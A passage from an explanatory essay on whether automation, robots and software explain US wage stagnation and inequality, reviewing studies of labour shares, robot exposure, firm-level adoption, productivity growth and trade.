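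The data are also thinnest for the early years. The industry accounts that Acemoglu and Restrepo use for labour shares begin in 1987, so their 2025 paper scales up the change between 1987 and 2016 to cover 36 years. An industry that automated heavily between 1980 and 1986 and little afterwards would look barely automated.

In the most demanding test, Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for the possibilities that routine workers lost ground in every industry and that workers in industries with falling labour shares lost ground whatever their job. Displacement could then matter only if routine workers did especially badly in the industries that automated. It still explained 69 percent of the changes in pay between groups, which is strong evidence for the theory.

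But that result depends on how easily firms can substitute capital for labour when wages rise. The baseline assumes that when the relative cost of labour rises by 1 percent, firms use 1 percent less of it relative to capital, which leaves the labour share unchanged. If the response is assumed to be 0.8 percent, displacement explains 88 percent in the demanding test. If it is assumed to be 1.2 percent, displacement explains 29 percent, and the coefficient is no longer distinguishable from zero. In the 2025 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo adopt other economists' estimate of 0.6, which favours their explanation. Readers who trust that estimate have good reason to trust the demanding test too.

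The results for men and women are harder to reconcile with the theory. Without controls, each point of displacement lowered men's and women's pay by about the same amount. With controls for education and manufacturing, the coefficient was about −0.8 for men and between −2.7 and −3.9 for women. The model doesn't explain why losing the same share of tasks should lower women's pay three to five times as much as men's. In one version, displacement explains 112 percent of the variation among women, which is possible only if other factors had the opposite effect. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* reports nearly identical effects for the two sexes, so the gap may come from the way these controls overlap with women's jobs. Whatever the reason, the separate estimates for women deserve little weight.

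### Unions and markups

Weaker unions would also lower the labour share and hurt many of the same men. Higher markups, the amount by which firms' prices exceed their costs, would lower the labour share too. If a company raises its prices and changes nothing else, workers' share of its income falls, and the displacement measure wrongly counts the fall as automation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for both rising markups and the decline of unions. They calculated how much markups had risen in the industries where each group worked, and in the industries where it did routine work. They also subtracted the estimated rise in markups from the fall in each industry's labour share before calculating displacement. They controlled for the decline of unions in a similar way. None of these checks changed the estimated effect of displacement much.

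How reassuring this is depends on how good the controls are. The control for unions measures the fall in membership in a group's own industries. If union contracts had also raised pay at non-union firms that wanted to keep organizers out, or had set a standard for men without degrees in general, losing them would lower pay far outside the industries that lost members, and the control would miss that. Markups are hard to measure because company accounts don't record what one more unit costs to make. The controls for market concentration use sales, which may indicate a firm's power over its customers but are a poor guide to its power over its workers.

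In the supplement's comparison of industries, adding the fall in unionization lowers the share of labour-share changes that technology explains from 45 to 40 percent. The estimated effect of robots shrinks by a fifth and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the effects of software and dedicated machinery persist. The estimated effect of unions is about as large as its standard error. The 49 industries are too few to distinguish a modest union effect from none, but the results make it unlikely that unions account for the whole pattern.

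Acemoglu and Restrepo find in their 2025 paper that industries with higher rents automated more, which makes the two causes harder to separate. A union wage is one source of rents, so both causes are at work when a company buys robots to escape its union wage bill. The robots might not have been worth buying at a lower wage, and the union might have kept the wage high if there had been no robots. A regression that estimates the effect of each cause while holding the other constant has no good way to divide the change in pay between them in such a case.

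### Inequality inside the groups

All these percentages describe differences between the average pay of 500 groups. The average for university-educated white men in their forties includes surgeons, schoolteachers and chief executives, and the calculation doesn't measure the differences in pay among them. It also leaves out almost all of the surge in pay at the top 1 percent, because the executives and financiers who received it belong to groups that lost hardly any tasks to automation.

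Automation may even have narrowed pay gaps within the groups it hurt, because it removed their best-paid jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo use this to explain why inequality among workers without degrees stopped growing and then fell after the 1990s, while inequality among graduates continued to rise. The explanation is plausible, but on their account automation can't be a reason why pay among similar workers grew more unequal.

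The Economic Policy Institute's estimate implies that about 40 percent of the rise in wage inequality was between education groups. If automation explains 52 percent of that part, it explains roughly a fifth of the total rise. Katz puts the part between education groups at 54 percent, which would raise automation's share to 28 percent. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the 500 groups also differ by age, sex, race and birthplace, or lower if automation narrowed gaps within groups.

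## What happened to the workers and places that new machines reached?

Economists have also studied how particular machines affected towns, firms and careers. Industrial robots are the best-documented case, because the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, surveys suppliers every year. It counts only machines that work without an operator and that engineers can reprogram for several tasks, such as welding, painting or packing, so it excludes looms, lifts and cranes. The number of robots in the United States grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, which added about one robot for every thousand workers. Carmakers use more than a third of all industrial robots.

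### Robots in American towns

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Nobody records how many robots each zone has, so they predicted the number from its industries. If carmakers install 20 robots per thousand workers, a zone where a tenth of the workers make cars is predicted to have two robots per thousand workers from carmaking, and a zone without car plants is predicted to have none. American firms might have bought robots because their industries were already in trouble, so Acemoglu and Restrepo based the predictions on robot use in the same industries in five European countries that were further ahead with robots.

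For each extra robot per thousand workers, the share of people with a job fell by 0.39 percentage points and hourly pay fell by 0.77 percent, relative to zones that gained no robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Only a little over a third of the lost employment was in manufacturing. Most of the rest was in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Pay fell mainly in the bottom third of the wage distribution, though among workers without degrees it fell at almost all wage levels except the highest.

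The zones that later gained the most robots had followed the same trends as other zones from 1970 to 1990. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results hardly change when they leave out Detroit or control for Chinese imports. They also measured exposure to computers, and to capital equipment generally, in the same way. Neither reduced jobs or pay, and both seem to have raised them slightly. These findings make it less likely that the robot estimates merely reflect declining industries. They also mean that the losses found for robots can't be assumed to apply to office computers, which most versions of the technology explanation are about.

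### The same machines in Europe

Graetz and Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and lowered prices. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it did. IZA's *Robots at work boosting productivity without killing jobs*, a summary of an earlier version, also reports that wages rose.

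Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the American method to 402 German areas in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* and got a different result. Germany is a strong test of the claim that robots always destroy jobs, because the average area gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014.

| | Acemoglu and Restrepo | Graetz and Michaels | Dauth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
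| What they compared | Areas of the United States | Industries in 17 countries | Areas of Germany |
| Total jobs | About 6 fewer per robot | No significant change | No significant change |
| Factory jobs | Fewer | Not separated | 1.7 fewer per robot |
| Average pay | Fell | Rose | No significant change |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different effects. When a car plant lays off welders, the restaurant across the road loses customers. Studies that compare areas include that loss, but studies that compare industries mostly miss it, because restaurants use no robots and belong to another industry.

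Method can't explain the gap between the German and American results, since it was nearly the same. In Germany too, each robot meant fewer factory jobs, about 1.7, although Dauth and colleagues put the displacement at around half the American size. The larger difference was outside the factories, where German areas gained about two service jobs per robot, mostly in firms that sell services to other businesses, such as computing, cleaning and security. The gains came chiefly from robots in the car industry, which exports heavily, so cheaper production could raise sales substantially. The estimates for factory and service jobs are both smaller than twice their standard errors, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the rough balance between them is believable.

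In Germany, people already employed in exposed factories also became more likely to stay at the same plant, usually in a different and better-paid job. The plants cut back on hiring instead of laying people off, and young people who would once have gone into manufacturing started in services or went to university. Job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which suggests that a robot's effect depends partly on the rules under which an employer installs it.

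Average earnings in exposed German industries hardly changed, but workers who stayed at their plants gained, while those who had to leave lost a good deal and did not easily recover. Robots therefore widened pay gaps among similar factory workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of the United States, automation narrows gaps within the groups it hurts, so that part of their theory may not apply in other countries.

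### Why firms that buy robots hire more people

Studies of individual firms have found much better outcomes. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their workforce by more than 50 percent over the next 18 years, while firms that never used robots shrank by more than 20 percent. Much of that difference had other causes, because the firms that bought robots were already larger and more productive. Koch and colleagues therefore gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand. After this adjustment, they found that robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employment by about 10 percent.

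Some of this came from losses for workers elsewhere in the industry. Koch and colleagues estimate that when robot-using firms' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to half, the other firms lose 10 percent of their jobs. Firms that did not adopt robots also closed more often.

Both results can hold at once. In an invented industry, five firms each employ 100 people and make 1,000 valves a year. One buys robots and now needs 7 workers per 100 valves instead of 10. It cuts its price and sells 1,600 valves, which takes 112 workers. Cheaper valves raise total sales only from 5,000 to 5,200, so the other four firms sell 900 each and need 90 workers each.

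| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 100 | 112 |
| Four other firms | 400 | 360 |
| Whole industry | 500 | 472 |

A researcher who compared the firm with its rivals would conclude that the robots had created jobs, but the researcher's estimate for the whole industry would be off by 28 workers.

French data show the same pattern. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but those firms employed a fifth of the sector's workers. Hours worked at the adopters rose by 10.9 percent relative to other firms in the same industry and area. Across an industry, however, with firms weighted by size, a 20-percentage-point increase in adoption was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in employment. Adopters' growth raised industry employment by 0.7 percent, while their competitors' losses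 lowered it by 3.9 percent. This estimate leaves out any jobs that cheaper French goods created in other industries, so it overstates the job losses in the economy as a whole.

A newer American study in *Robots and Work*, Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), covers plants between 2010 and 2022. Employment rose by 15 percent at plants that adopted robots, compared with similar plants in the same industry and labour market. Plants that did not adopt robots lost jobs.

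The pay figures matter more than the job counts for the question of stagnant wages. At the French firms that adopted robots, output per hour rose by almost 10 percent relative to other firms and hourly pay by 0.9 percent. The pay gain disappears when large firms are given more weight. In Spain, the average wage at adopting firms did not change, according to Koch and colleagues' VoxEU summary, *Robots and firms*. So even at the firms that gained most from robots, workers received hardly any of the extra output as higher hourly pay. This resembles the national gap between productivity and pay, though on a small scale and over only a few years.

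### Following the people

A growing firm can still displace some of its workers. *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos, Salomons and van den Berge, 2025) tracked Dutch workers using administrative records and a direct measure of their employers' spending on automation. The data cover all private firms outside finance, so they include warehouses and shops as well as factories. Firms tend to buy automation in large, occasional purchases. An earlier version, *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019), describes the design as a comparison based on the timing of those purchases, which avoids comparing firms that automate with firms that never would.

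Over five years, the average worker already at the firm lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings, or €3,600 for someone earning €40,000. Benefits replaced part of this. Workers lost earnings because they worked fewer days, as more of them left their employer and some spent time without a job. Older workers, people with middling education and staff of smaller firms did worst. When firms invested in computers instead, their workers had no such loss, which agrees with the American results for commuting zones.

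Dutch firms that automated grew faster than firms that did not, but the automating firms' employment growth slowed markedly around the time of the purchase (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020, *Firm-Level Automation*). Simple comparisons between the two groups can therefore be misleading.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, cover more of the period when American wages stagnated. They used Social Security earnings records from 1978 to 2016, linked to a survey that records each person's occupation. They used a language model to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and nonroutine, then measured how closely the text of breakthrough patents matched each kind of task. A patent that resembles an occupation's routine tasks counts as labour-saving for it, and one that resembles its nonroutine tasks counts as labour-augmenting, meaning it makes workers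 more productive. They compared workers with similar characteristics and past earnings whose industries patented different inventions.

Workers exposed to labour-saving inventions earned less afterwards, whether they worked in factories or offices and whether or not they had a degree, and the losses were about equal at every age. More than half of the average loss came from people who changed employers and took a large pay cut. Average pay in the affected jobs fell much less than the exposed workers' own pay, because the mix of people in those jobs changed.

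In jobs affected by labour-augmenting inventions, employment and total pay rose and newcomers earned more, but existing workers earned slightly less. Older and better-paid workers lost most. Kogan and colleagues suggest that the new tools made these workers' skills less valuable because those skills were tied to the old way of working. A new design program, for example, may raise demand for draughtsmen while a 55-year-old can no longer earn extra for superb work with pen and ruler.

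Matching the wording of patents to job descriptions measures exposure only indirectly, since many patented machines never reach a workplace. But such errors would normally make effects look smaller than they are, and the estimates are similar when the economists use only the variation in exposure that comes from earlier inventions in other fields of technology.

### The same software, two kinds of clerk

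In Autor and Thompson's study, computers took over much the same task, keeping records, from bookkeepers and inventory clerks. Keeping records was the simple part of the bookkeepers' job, which came to pay better, and the demanding part of the clerks' job, which came to pay worse.

Knowing whether a task is routine is therefore not enough to predict how automating it will affect pay. Katz lists both this result and the finding that the effect depends on whether automation affects many of an occupation's tasks or only a few.

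Higher pay in a job doesn't mean that the people who used to do it are better off. Suppose 100 bookkeepers earn $20 an hour. Software takes over the simple work, 60 of them stay and earn $24, and the other 40 move to jobs that pay $13. Pay in bookkeeping has risen by 20 percent, but the average for the original 100 has fallen to $19.60. Autor and Thompson explain the rise in bookkeeping pay, but the average for the original group also depends on where people go next, which only records of individual workers can show.

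### Does AI follow the same pattern?

Machine learning can take on nonroutine tasks too, so whether work is routine is a poor guide to whether language models will affect it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) cites preliminary evidence from Iscenko and colleagues (2026) that jobs exposed to AI include both routine and nonroutine mental work.

Computers mostly helped educated workers, but in the early studies that Katz reviews, of professional writers, customer-support agents, programmers and taxi drivers, AI tools raised productivity most for novices and the less skilled. In Autor and Thompson's terms, this could either lower or raise the pay of experienced workers. If AI lets a beginner do nearly as well as a veteran, expertise becomes less scarce and the veteran's pay may fall. If it only removes the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners, experienced staff may earn more while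 beginners struggle to get hired.

In the first large study of chatbots and pay, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they found almost no difference in earnings or hours between workers who used chatbots and those who didn't. Katz also cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), who found no effect on employment or unemployment using several measures of exposure. But Johnston and Makridis (2025) found modest gains in wages and jobs where AI mostly helps workers, and losses where it mostly replaces them.

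Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found signs of weaker entry-level hiring in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In the August 2025 version of their paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, even within the same firms. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held up, and pay had barely moved. One would expect this pattern if firms were automating beginners' tasks, and it resembles what happened in German factories. But interest rates also rose in those years and a hiring boom in technology ended, which may have hurt young programmers more than their older colleagues.

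All of these studies are about chatbots that people asked one question at a time, and AI systems have since become far more capable. So AI's small effects on pay by 2025 are weak evidence about its effects in later years, but they show that AI can't be a cause of wage stagnation that began in the 1970s.

### From local losses to national wages

Multiplying six jobs per robot by the number of robots in the country would overstate national job losses, because the estimate compares exposed zones with others and so leaves out any gains shared by all zones. When Michigan carmakers install robots, for example, cars become cheaper in Oregon, and shareholders in Florida collect some of the profit.

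To allow for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model in which zones trade with one another. They assumed a 30 percent cost saving from robots and that each robot does the work of three people. In this model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers hourly pay nationally by 0.42 percent and eliminates about 3.3 jobs per robot, a little over half the local figures. They advise more caution about these numbers than about the local ones. In a version that runs to 2014, robots lower hourly pay by about 1 percent in total.

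That is very little next to the gap of nearly 60 percentage points between growth in productivity and growth in typical pay since 1979. It is also hard to reconcile with the calculation in which robots alone explained 39 percent of the changes in pay between groups. Even if the whole 1 percent had fallen on a fifth of the workforce, their pay would be only 5 percent lower, or somewhat more if they started with low wages, whereas the most exposed fifth of workers fell behind the least exposed by almost 40 points. Robots also can't explain the fall in typical pay during the 1980s, because they began to spread rapidly only in the 1990s.

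Machines other than robots might have done more damage. Benmelech and Zator, cited by Kogan and colleagues, calculate that robots account for less than 0.3 percent of spending on equipment, and labour-saving patents cover far more kinds of work. But the worker-level comparison leaves out gains that an industry's workers share. When Kogan and colleagues relaxed their controls to include those gains, new technology of both kinds was associated with higher earnings for other workers in the same industry. They do not combine the losses and gains into a national total.

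Studies of existing employees can also miss a loss. A German car worker who keeps a job until retirement has no recorded pay cut, and neither does a school-leaver who starts in a shop instead of getting such a job. National wage figures compare one generation of young workers with the next, so the full change would appear in them.

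## If machines were replacing workers, why was productivity growth so slow?

When a machine takes over someone's work, an employer can produce the same amount with fewer hours of labour, so productivity, or output per hour, should rise. If machines had replaced American workers on a large scale after the 1970s, productivity should have grown quickly. Instead it grew much more slowly than in the previous 25 years, when typical pay was rising fast.

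### Pay growth lost to slow productivity

The table gives average yearly growth in the Economic Policy Institute's two series, measured from first quarter to first quarter. The last three rows compare each period with 1948–73. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Percent a year | 1948–73 | 1973–95 | 1995–2005 | 2005–26 | All of 1973–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net productivity | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
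| Typical pay | 2.7 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gap between them | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pay growth lost since 1948–73 | | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Lost to slower productivity | | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Lost to a faster-growing gap | | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Slower productivity growth accounts for about 85 percent of the pay growth lost since 1973, if the small yearly gap between productivity growth and typical pay growth during the postwar boom is treated as normal. The share is about 70 percent if the baseline is typical pay growing exactly as fast as productivity.

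Suppose a worker's pay and benefits now come to $40 an hour. If typical pay had kept up with actual productivity since 1973, the worker would get about $59. If productivity had kept growing at its postwar rate and the gap between pay and productivity had still widened as it did, the figure would be about $104. Nobody knows whether the postwar rate could have lasted, but the comparison shows how much a lower growth rate reduces pay over half a century.

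The period from 1973 to 1995 combines two episodes. Until late 1979, productivity hardly grew. From then until early 1995, it grew by 1.1 percent a year while typical pay fell by 0.1 percent a year, so the gap between them widened by 1.2 points a year, faster than in any of the table's four periods. After 2005 the gap widened no faster than it had in the 1950s and 1960s, and slow productivity growth accounted for the whole shortfall in pay growth.

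### Looking for automation in the investment figures

Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens made the best-known version of the objection in a 2017 report for the Economic Policy Institute (EPI). They argued that firms can't replace many workers without buying equipment and software, and that the results should show up in productivity. The growth rates below come from John Fernald's data at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. His productivity series differs from EPI's and is higher in some periods.

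| Percent a year | 1947–73 | 1973–95 | 1995–2002 | 2002–07 | 2007–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| All capital | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| IT hardware | 10.6 | 12.9 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Software | – | 16.4 | 16.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Growth slows after 2002 in every row of the table. The Economic Policy Institute concludes that automation is unlikely to have been a major cause of wage stagnation or inequality in the past two decades.

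Between 1973 and 1995, when typical pay stagnated, the capital stock grew about as fast as it had during the boom, and firms bought hardware at a faster rate, yet growth in output per hour fell by more than half. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The automation explanation therefore roughly fits the investment figures for those years but not the productivity figures.

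The slower growth in software after 2002 also weakens the case for blaming automation less than it seems to, because the percentages apply to a much larger stock. At the rates in the table, the stock of software grew about eightyfold between 1973 and 2002, so a rise of 6.5 percent in 2003 added more than twice as much software as a rise of 16.4 percent in 1990. The investment figures can't show whether the number of workers displaced depends on the amount of software added or on its percentage growth.

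But the same arithmetic makes it harder to blame computers for the pay stagnation, because of the timing. In 1985 American firms had less than a tenth of the software they would have in 2002. Typical pay fell by 6 percent between the end of 1978 and the end of 1990, and about three quarters of that fall had happened by early 1981, months before IBM sold its first personal computer. Prices were rising very fast in those years, and wages did not keep up. Industrial robots became common later still, though other kinds of machinery could have displaced workers earlier.

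Mishel and Bivens also measured how quickly employment shifted between occupations. For each decade, they calculated how much each of 250 occupations' share of employment changed, added up the changes, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halved the total to avoid counting the same shift twice. If clerks fall from 10 to 7 percent of workers, nurses rise from 5 to 7 percent and drivers rise from 5 to 6 percent, the measure is 3 percent of employment.

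The mix of occupations changed at a fairly steady pace from 1940 to 1980, and more slowly in every period afterwards. Since 2000 the pace has been half that of 1940–80. This is good evidence against a recent surge of automation, but weaker evidence against automation that continued at an ordinary pace or changed the work within occupations, as it did for bookkeepers and inventory clerks. Rapid changes in occupations are compatible with rising pay, since the fastest changes came in decades that were mostly good for typical workers.

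### Does faster productivity growth widen the gap?

Anna Stansbury of MIT and Lawrence Summers of Harvard proposed a more direct test. Technology that displaces workers raises productivity while holding down their pay. If such technology opened the gap between productivity and typical pay, the gap should widen faster in years when productivity grows faster, and an extra percentage point of productivity growth should do little for typical pay. If the cause is unrelated to productivity, such as weaker unions, an extra point should still add about a point to typical pay growth, even though pay is falling behind overall.

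They compare pay to the water level in a bucket and productivity growth to the hose filling it. If the level barely rises, the hose may be leaking, in which case opening the tap further won't help much. Or the bucket may have a hole, in which case more water does help.

In their 2019 paper, Stansbury and Summers found that faster productivity growth reached typical American workers almost one for one. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021), in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada*, extended the data to 2019 and added a second country. They averaged growth over three years, to smooth out the noise, and controlled for unemployment. In recent decades, one extra point of American productivity growth went together with this much extra growth in pay:

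| Whose pay | Extra pay growth (points) |
|---|---|
| Average worker | 0.6–0.8 |
| Median worker | 0.5–0.7 |
| Production and nonsupervisory workers | 0.3–0.9 |

All the American estimates were clearly above zero, and many were statistically indistinguishable from one. The ranges reflect different periods, price indexes and averaging methods.

If an extra point of productivity growth adds only 0.6 points to typical pay growth, it widens the gap between productivity and typical pay by 0.4 points, so technology could explain part of the gap. But this effect can't explain why the gap widened faster after 1973, when productivity growth was 1.8 points a year slower. The slowdown should have reduced the widening by about 0.7 points a year. Instead, the gap widened 0.3 points a year faster than before, so something else must have held down typical pay.

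Evidence from the late 1990s supports the same conclusion. Productivity grew about twice as fast between 1995 and 2005 as between 1979 and 1995, yet the gap widened slightly more slowly. An EPI report on artificial intelligence found waves of public alarm about technology in the early 1980s, the early 2000s and the 2010s, but none in the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity was accelerating. Unemployment was low then, and most workers were getting raises.

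### How much weight the test can bear

EPI replied to the first version of Stansbury and Summers's paper by rerunning one of its regressions, which had controlled for changes in unemployment. When EPI added the level of unemployment, as is more usual, the link between productivity and the pay of production workers since the mid-1970s fell from 0.6 to 0.5. When it left out the late 1990s, the link fell to 0.3 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The result is fragile because it depends so much on one good half-decade, especially since unemployment was also unusually low in those years.

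EPI's version of the regression also estimates how fast typical pay would have grown with no change in productivity or unemployment. The estimate is 2.5 percent a year before 1973 and about zero after the mid-1970s. Average unemployment was 1.8 points higher in the later period. EPI blames policy for both changes, but the regression doesn't identify a cause. The "other forces" that Stansbury and Summers describe include anything that moved typical pay independently of productivity.

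The Canadian results are weaker. An extra point of productivity growth was associated with 0.3 to 0.7 points of extra growth in average pay, and the estimates for recent decades were too imprecise to rule out zero. Greenspon and colleagues found no link for median pay in Canada, though they warn that their data on median hours are poor. They suggest that events abroad largely determine both productivity and pay in a small, open economy. They tested this by repeating the exercise for regions of the United States about the size of Canada, and got estimates as low as the Canadian ones. Their explanation seems reasonable, but it also means that the strong link appears mainly in national figures for the United States.

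A three-year average is also too short to capture much of the damage if displaced workers lose ground over the ten years after firms buy new machines. Short periods can be noisy, too. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.0 percent and typical pay by 0.4 percent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's newer release. The gap widened by 1.6 points, about four times its average annual pace since 2005. If it kept widening that fast for a few more years, that would be evidence for the technology explanation, but a single year is not.

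### Machines that save little money

Acemoglu and Restrepo answer the objection differently, arguing that automation can displace many workers without adding much to productivity. In their task model, a group's relative pay depends on how many of its tasks machines take over, while the productivity gain depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers they replace.

Suppose a company spends $100, including $10 on clerks who enter data. Software that does the same work for $7 cuts the company's costs by 3 percent, while software that costs $9.50 cuts them by only half a percent. In both cases the clerks lose the whole $10. Acemoglu has given self-checkout machines as a real example of automation that saves little, since they mostly move the work of scanning groceries from cashiers to customers.

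This removes one of the race model's biggest problems, that it requires faster productivity growth than the country had. *Unpacking Skill Bias* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compares how much growth in total factor productivity (TFP) each explanation requires to account for the rise in the college premium between 1963 and 1987. TFP growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The race model requires at least 1.9 percent a year. If machines took over the tasks of less educated workers and did them 30 percent more cheaply, 0.54 percent a year would have been enough.

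Their 2022 study estimated that automation raised TFP by 3.4 percent in total from 1980 to 2016, or about 0.1 percent a year. Net productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year over the same period. On these figures, automation contributed very little to output growth, even though it did more than any other technology to reshape relative pay.

In 2025 Acemoglu and Restrepo lowered the estimate further by allowing for jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the worker could earn elsewhere. The factory in the earlier example buys a $24 machine to replace a worker who costs $27 an hour and whose next best job pays $20. If the worker would produce $20 an hour in that job, the economy has spent $24 to free up $20 worth of labour and is $4 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings raised TFP by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, but that such losses cancelled 60 to 90 percent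 of the gain, leaving 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

These losses occur only if high pay reflects rents. If the factory paid $27 because the worker was unusually skilled, other employers would also pay about $27, and replacing the worker with a $24 machine would benefit everyone except perhaps the worker.

### Does the reply make the explanation impossible to refute?

The reply is coherent, and it answers the claim that mass displacement must produce fast productivity growth. But the small TFP gain is mostly an assumption. It comes from multiplying the amount of work automated by a 30 percent cost saving taken from industrial robots. Nobody has a comparable figure for all the software and machinery that firms bought over four decades. If the true saving was 50 percent, the gain before rents would be about two thirds larger. The low figure shows only that slow productivity growth is compatible with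 a lot of displacement, and doesn't confirm that automation raised productivity only a little.

A supporter can also explain fast productivity growth after the fact by saying the machines were good, and slow growth by saying they were poor, so national productivity figures can't count against the theory. Stansbury and Summers's test loses much of its force too, because it looks for a link between the gap and productivity growth, and it would barely detect machines that add 0.1 percent a year to productivity. Steady displacement at any such rate would be counted among the "other forces".

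The theory makes other predictions that can be tested. Labour's share of income should fall in the industries that automate, and pay should fall for the groups who did the routine work there. Acemoglu and Restrepo found both. Automation should also show up as investment, since firms have to buy even the machines that save them little money. The evidence fits this prediction less well. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, automation explains about twice as much of the changes in pay between groups after 2000 as before, but investment in hardware and software grew fastest in the earlier years and slowed sharply after 2002. The larger stock of machines in the later period helps to reconcile the two, but a supporter of the theory would need to show that displacement tracked the size of that stock.

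Low-gain automation also can't explain the productivity slowdown. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that replacing high-rent jobs offset at most 90 percent of a 3 percent gain, a loss of less than 0.1 percent a year. After 1973, annual productivity growth fell by about 1.8 percentage points. Automation could still be a cause of the gap between productivity and pay, or of changes in relative pay, but most of the lost pay growth needs another explanation.

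### What caused the slowdown of 1973?

Economists have not agreed on why productivity growth slowed. Oil seemed an obvious cause, because its price roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, just as productivity growth fell sharply. But energy is a small part of most firms' costs, and productivity growth did not recover when oil prices fell by about half in 1986. It averaged only 0.9 percent a year over the next nine years.

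The Economic Policy Institute suspects that the policies it blames for low pay, such as tolerance of high unemployment and the weakening of labour law, also slowed productivity growth, because growth became slower and less equal under them. But it dates the policy shift to the late 1970s, and productivity growth was already slow by then, totalling less than 1 percent between early 1973 and late 1979. Productivity growth also slowed after 1973 in most other rich countries, including some with much stronger unions. The policies could have prolonged the slowdown, but they probably did not start it.

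Fernald found in 1999 that the slowdown was worse in industries that use many vehicles. That fits the idea that the interstate highways gave productivity a large, one-time boost that ended when the network was nearly complete. The end of that boost can explain only part of the slowdown.

The economist Robert Gordon makes a broader version of the same argument. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and other inventions of the late nineteenth century raised productivity quickly for about fifty years, until around 1970, when most of the gains were used up. Computers gave a weaker boost that came late and lasted only about a decade, from 1994 to 2004. The institute's series fits this quite well, with growth of 2.2 percent a year between 1995 and 2005 and 1.3 percent afterwards. Critics reply that a similar boost could come again, and the theory does little to explain why growth dropped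 so abruptly in 1973. If Gordon is right, technology held down typical pay for much of the past half-century mainly by improving too slowly.

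## How much did trade and offshoring contribute?

Slow productivity growth explains most of the lost pay growth, but it does not explain why typical pay fell behind productivity or why workers without degrees fell behind graduates. Imports might explain some of both. A shirt from a Chinese factory can replace an American seamstress's work much as a machine would, so imports and automation can hurt many of the same workers.

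### How imports can lower pay

Poor countries have many workers with little schooling, so they tend to export clothes, shoes, toys and other goods that take a lot of those workers' time. In a simple model, a rich country makes only two things. A crate of shirts takes four hours of high-school workers' time and one hour of graduates' time, while a machine part takes one hour of high-school workers' time and four hours of graduates' time. Competition keeps each price equal to the cost of the labour. Cheap imports then push the price of shirts down by 10 percent.

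| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crate of shirts | $60 | $54 |
| Machine part | $90 | $90 |
| High-school wage | $10 | $8.40 |
| Graduate wage | $20 | $20.40 |

At the old wages, a crate of shirts that sells for $54 costs $60 to make, so shirt factories start to close. Each crate they stop making frees four hours of high-school workers' time but only one hour of graduates' time, while the makers of machine parts want mostly graduates. By the time shirt factories break even again, high-school workers' pay has fallen 16 percent and graduates' pay has risen slightly. High-school workers' real wages fall too, because shirts are only 10 percent cheaper and machine parts cost the same. Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson worked out this result in 1941, and it can hold even when trade makes the country as a whole richer. So trade, unlike the race between education and technology, can explain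 falling real pay.

Offshoring works more like automation. When a jeans company sends its sewing to Mexico and keeps design and marketing at home, its sewing workers lose their tasks and have to compete for other work. Jeans also become cheaper to make, so the company sells more of them and needs more designers. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model has the same two opposing effects, with a machine in place of the foreign worker.

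### The debate of the 1990s

Robert Lawrence and Matthew Slaughter tested the first step of this argument in 1993. If cheap imports were lowering the pay of high-school-educated workers, the goods that production workers make should have become cheaper relative to other goods. Lawrence and Slaughter found no such fall during the 1980s. They also pointed out that cheaper production workers should have led every industry to hire more of them, but almost every industry was shifting towards office and laboratory staff, which fits better with new technology. A year later, Jeffrey Sachs and Howard Shatz did find a small fall in relative prices when they excluded computers, so the price evidence was less solid than it looked.

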